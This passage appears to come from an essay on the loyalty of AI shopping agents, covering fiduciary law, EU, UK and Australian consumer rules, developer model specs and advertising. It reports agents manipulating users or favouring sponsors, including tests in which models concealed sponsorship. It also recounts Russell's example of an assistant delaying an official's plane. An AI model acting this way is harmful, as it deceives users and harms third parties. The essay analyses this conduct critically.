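Under the Restatement, an agent is a person who consents to act for someone else. Software isn't a legal person and can't be sued for its commission. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) therefore places the duties on the developer. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgment. Lange argues that developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant to present itself as acting for the user and to invite the user's reliance.

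Whether they have done so depends on what the assistant is for, how much it encourages people to disclose and how long they are likely to use it. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the test if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and entrusts it with personal information. Ines's agent would probably qualify, but a chatbot that helps someone once on a shop's website probably wouldn't. If one company trains a model and another runs the assistant, each owes duties for the parts it controls.

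A developer, like the jockey, can breach these duties without harming anyone. Lange's conclusion would therefore apply to a developer that rewards its agent for sales, even if the purchases suited the users.

This is a philosophical argument that draws on legal doctrine, and courts might not accept it. Jack Balkin's related proposal to treat online services as "information fiduciaries" has met sustained criticism. Lina Khan and David Pozen pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from conduct that loyalty to users would rule out. A duty to users would be of little use unless it took priority in such conflicts.

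#### Terms of service can waive duties

A developer could state in its terms of service that the agent may favour commercial partners. Some scholars, including Easterbrook and Fischel, regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which suggests that the parties can agree to different ones. But DeMott writes that open-ended advance consent to disloyalty is ineffective. According to Lange, the law typically holds fiduciaries to what they have undertaken through their conduct, even if a contract disclaims it. A company that advertises its agent as "your personal shopper" might therefore be unable to disclaim that role in its terms.

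That answer helps only where a fiduciary relationship exists. If a court decided that the developer had merely sold a service, the user would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

#### Consent by click is thin

The rules on consent depend on the principal considering the facts. People who use an agent to save time may click "agree" without reading, and approving each commission separately would use up the time they wanted to save. Aguirre and colleagues expect companies either to bury their conflicts in unread documents or to announce them so often that people dismiss the notices. Experiments support this concern, since labels did little to protect people from a chatbot's influence.

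This is a good argument against relying on consent, but it strengthens the case for loyalty. If users can't realistically evaluate a conflict, the developer should deal with it. Lange cites three options from fiduciary law: eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or cease the activity. A developer could eliminate the conflict over headphones by refusing commissions. Taking the same fixed amount from every seller would partly neutralise it, because no pair would earn the developer more than another, but the agent would still have a reason to prefer any purchase to none. If neither worked, the developer could stop the agent from giving advice about headphones.

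#### Loyalty to the user can harm others

Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user accidentally arranges dinner with the secretary-general for the night of his own wedding anniversary, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own concern for other people, and that developers should also set a minimum weight for other people's interests. The minimum is necessary because some users care little about others. Agency law also limits the duty of loyalty in this way, since an agent doesn't have to follow unlawful instructions.

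### What consumer law forbids

No jurisdiction discussed here imposes a general duty of loyalty on shopping agents. Existing rules mostly forbid particular kinds of influence, which leaves a developer free to favour its own interests in other ways.

#### European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

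The law covers more than subliminal techniques, which are hidden by definition. The act's preamble also mentions manipulative techniques that people are aware of and still can't control or resist, so the law departs from the hidden-influence account of manipulation. It also doesn't require the company to intend the harm.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most bad purchases. Paying $60 too much for headphones would hardly qualify, but a payday loan might if an agent pushed it on someone already in financial trouble. A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, but only if they materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older EU law, covers misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. Aggressive practices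 include harassment and undue influence, which the customer may be fully aware of.

The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interface design, among other things. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal would still need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, so the act doesn't yet bind anyone. Whether it will apply to open influence depends on the final wording.

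#### United Kingdom

In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", especially if a company optimises it for engagement or sales. The CMA considers an agent likely to be unlawful if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. The conduct doesn't have to be hidden to be unlawful. People usually notice pressure, but the CMA warns that personalisation could make steering harder to see.

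This standard would cover much smaller losses than Article 5 of the AI Act does. The headphones buyer could object to a false deadline without showing significant harm. The word "steers" could even cover a one-sided question, but the CMA requires proof of harm to the consumer's economic interests, which would be hard to provide.

Businesses are responsible for what their agents do. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Downes explains that this applies to a retailer even if another company designed its agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. An agent that compares deals must disclose how it ranks them and any links with suppliers. It is less clear who is responsible if a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini sends a shopper to a fraudulent retailer. The rules are therefore clearest for agents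 that openly work for a shop, although users have more reason to expect loyalty from their own assistants.

#### Australia

The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct. Openly influencing a consumer can break this law, but only if it creates, or is likely to create, a false impression. A false countdown does this, but an open attempt to make the consumer feel guilty may not. According to the law firm JWS (2026), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has identified gaps in the law on conduct that manipulates consumers and wants a new ban on unfair practices. Such a ban could also cover open manipulation.

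JWS reported in February that the draft law would take effect on 1 July 2027 if passed. In *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (21 November 2026), assistant minister Leigh listed a crackdown on unfair trading practices and subscription traps among the government's consumer protections. The list also includes raising the maximum penalty for breaches of the consumer law to $100 million. Leigh advised shoppers not to let countdown timers rush them, but that won't help someone whose agent is responding to the timer.

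In a review of recent developments in AI, including agents, the ACCC warned that combining AI products with large technology companies' existing services could make consumers less able or less willing to switch providers. A user who can't easily leave has little protection against a disloyal agent, even if they know about its conflicts of interest.

### Rules that developers set for their models

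Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat users. These rules go further than consumer law in some respects, although users generally can't enforce them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also tells Claude that if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An agent that saves its proposals for late at night because the user spends more when tired would fail this test.

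An agent could pass the disclosure test and still manipulate its user, for example by openly making them feel guilty about cancelling. Failing the test is therefore a warning sign, but passing it doesn't make a tactic acceptable, because the constitution's other rules still apply. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does for users, but they may not direct it to work against users' basic interests. A shop could have Claude discuss only the shop's own headphones, but it could not have Claude invent a deadline to sell them.

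Under the versions of OpenAI's Model Spec published in late 2025, a model doing a delegated task should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must stop to check. When deciding whether to ask a clarifying question, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, much as in the basic rule for questions.

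The Model Spec also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This covers the accurate but one-sided pitch for the $190 headphones more directly than a ban on deception would. But it is debatable whether the rule applies when a business tells the model to promote a sponsor, since the agenda then comes from the business.

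Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. In Wu and colleagues' tests, older models from both companies sometimes favoured a sponsor or did not disclose the sponsorship. Auditors should therefore test how an agent behaves as well as read its developer's rules.

### Agents that work for users or on them

Consumer organisations generally want more than a ban on the worst practices. In *Building Consumer Agency*, the American non-profit Consumer Reports distinguishes "agents that work for you, and agents that work on you". It calls for agents with a strong duty of loyalty and imagines a personal consumer advocate for everyone. These advocates could negotiate with companies, find patterns across many customers' complaints and organise collective action. Consumer Reports doubts that consumers can rely on regulators to bring this about, so it hopes start-ups, businesses and public interest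 groups will invest in it.

The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) calls agents a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", meaning the use of personal data to set each customer's price. A loyal agent would have to protect the user's information as well as choose the right product, since a shop can use what the agent passes on to charge the user more.

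#### The case for advertising

Somebody has to pay for these agents, and many people can't or won't spend $20 a month. Advertising already pays for free search engines and social networks. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT, it argued that the revenue would let more people use its products with fewer limits. It also promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. *Black Friday shoppers turn to AI for deals that still need checking* (2026) reports that Google has also been adding ads to some of its AI tools, and that both companies say they label their ads.

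Ads can also help the buyer. A small manufacturer may make better headphones than its famous competitors but have too few reviews for an agent to find them. An ad gives the manufacturer a chance to reach customers, who can ignore it if the headphones don't suit them.

Sellers have good reason to pay. Bartholomew cites Mastercard's report that its AI shopping assistant converts 15% to 20% more shoppers into buyers than traditional search does, while Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell". The higher conversion rate could mean that people find suitable products more easily, or that the assistant talks them into purchases they would otherwise have skipped. We can't tell which from the figure alone, and a company that earns money either way has little reason to investigate.

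The case for advertising is strongest when the agent's choices have no effect on what advertisers pay. A labelled ad beside a list of headphones can meet this condition if the company keeps its promise to separate ads from the list. But such an ad works only if someone sees it. When an agent orders detergent while Ines is asleep, nobody does, and a seller would gain much more by paying to influence the order itself. As people delegate more purchases, companies that depend on advertising will therefore have more incentive to sell influence over the agent's decisions.

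Offering an agent for free also doesn't justify disloyalty. The Restatement's definition of agency doesn't mention payment, so a friend who agrees to buy headphones for someone as a favour can owe the same loyalty as someone paid to do it. A developer may give free users fewer searches or a slower model without being disloyal. But if it lets sellers pay to change what the agent buys, people who can't afford a subscription will get agents that serve the sellers.
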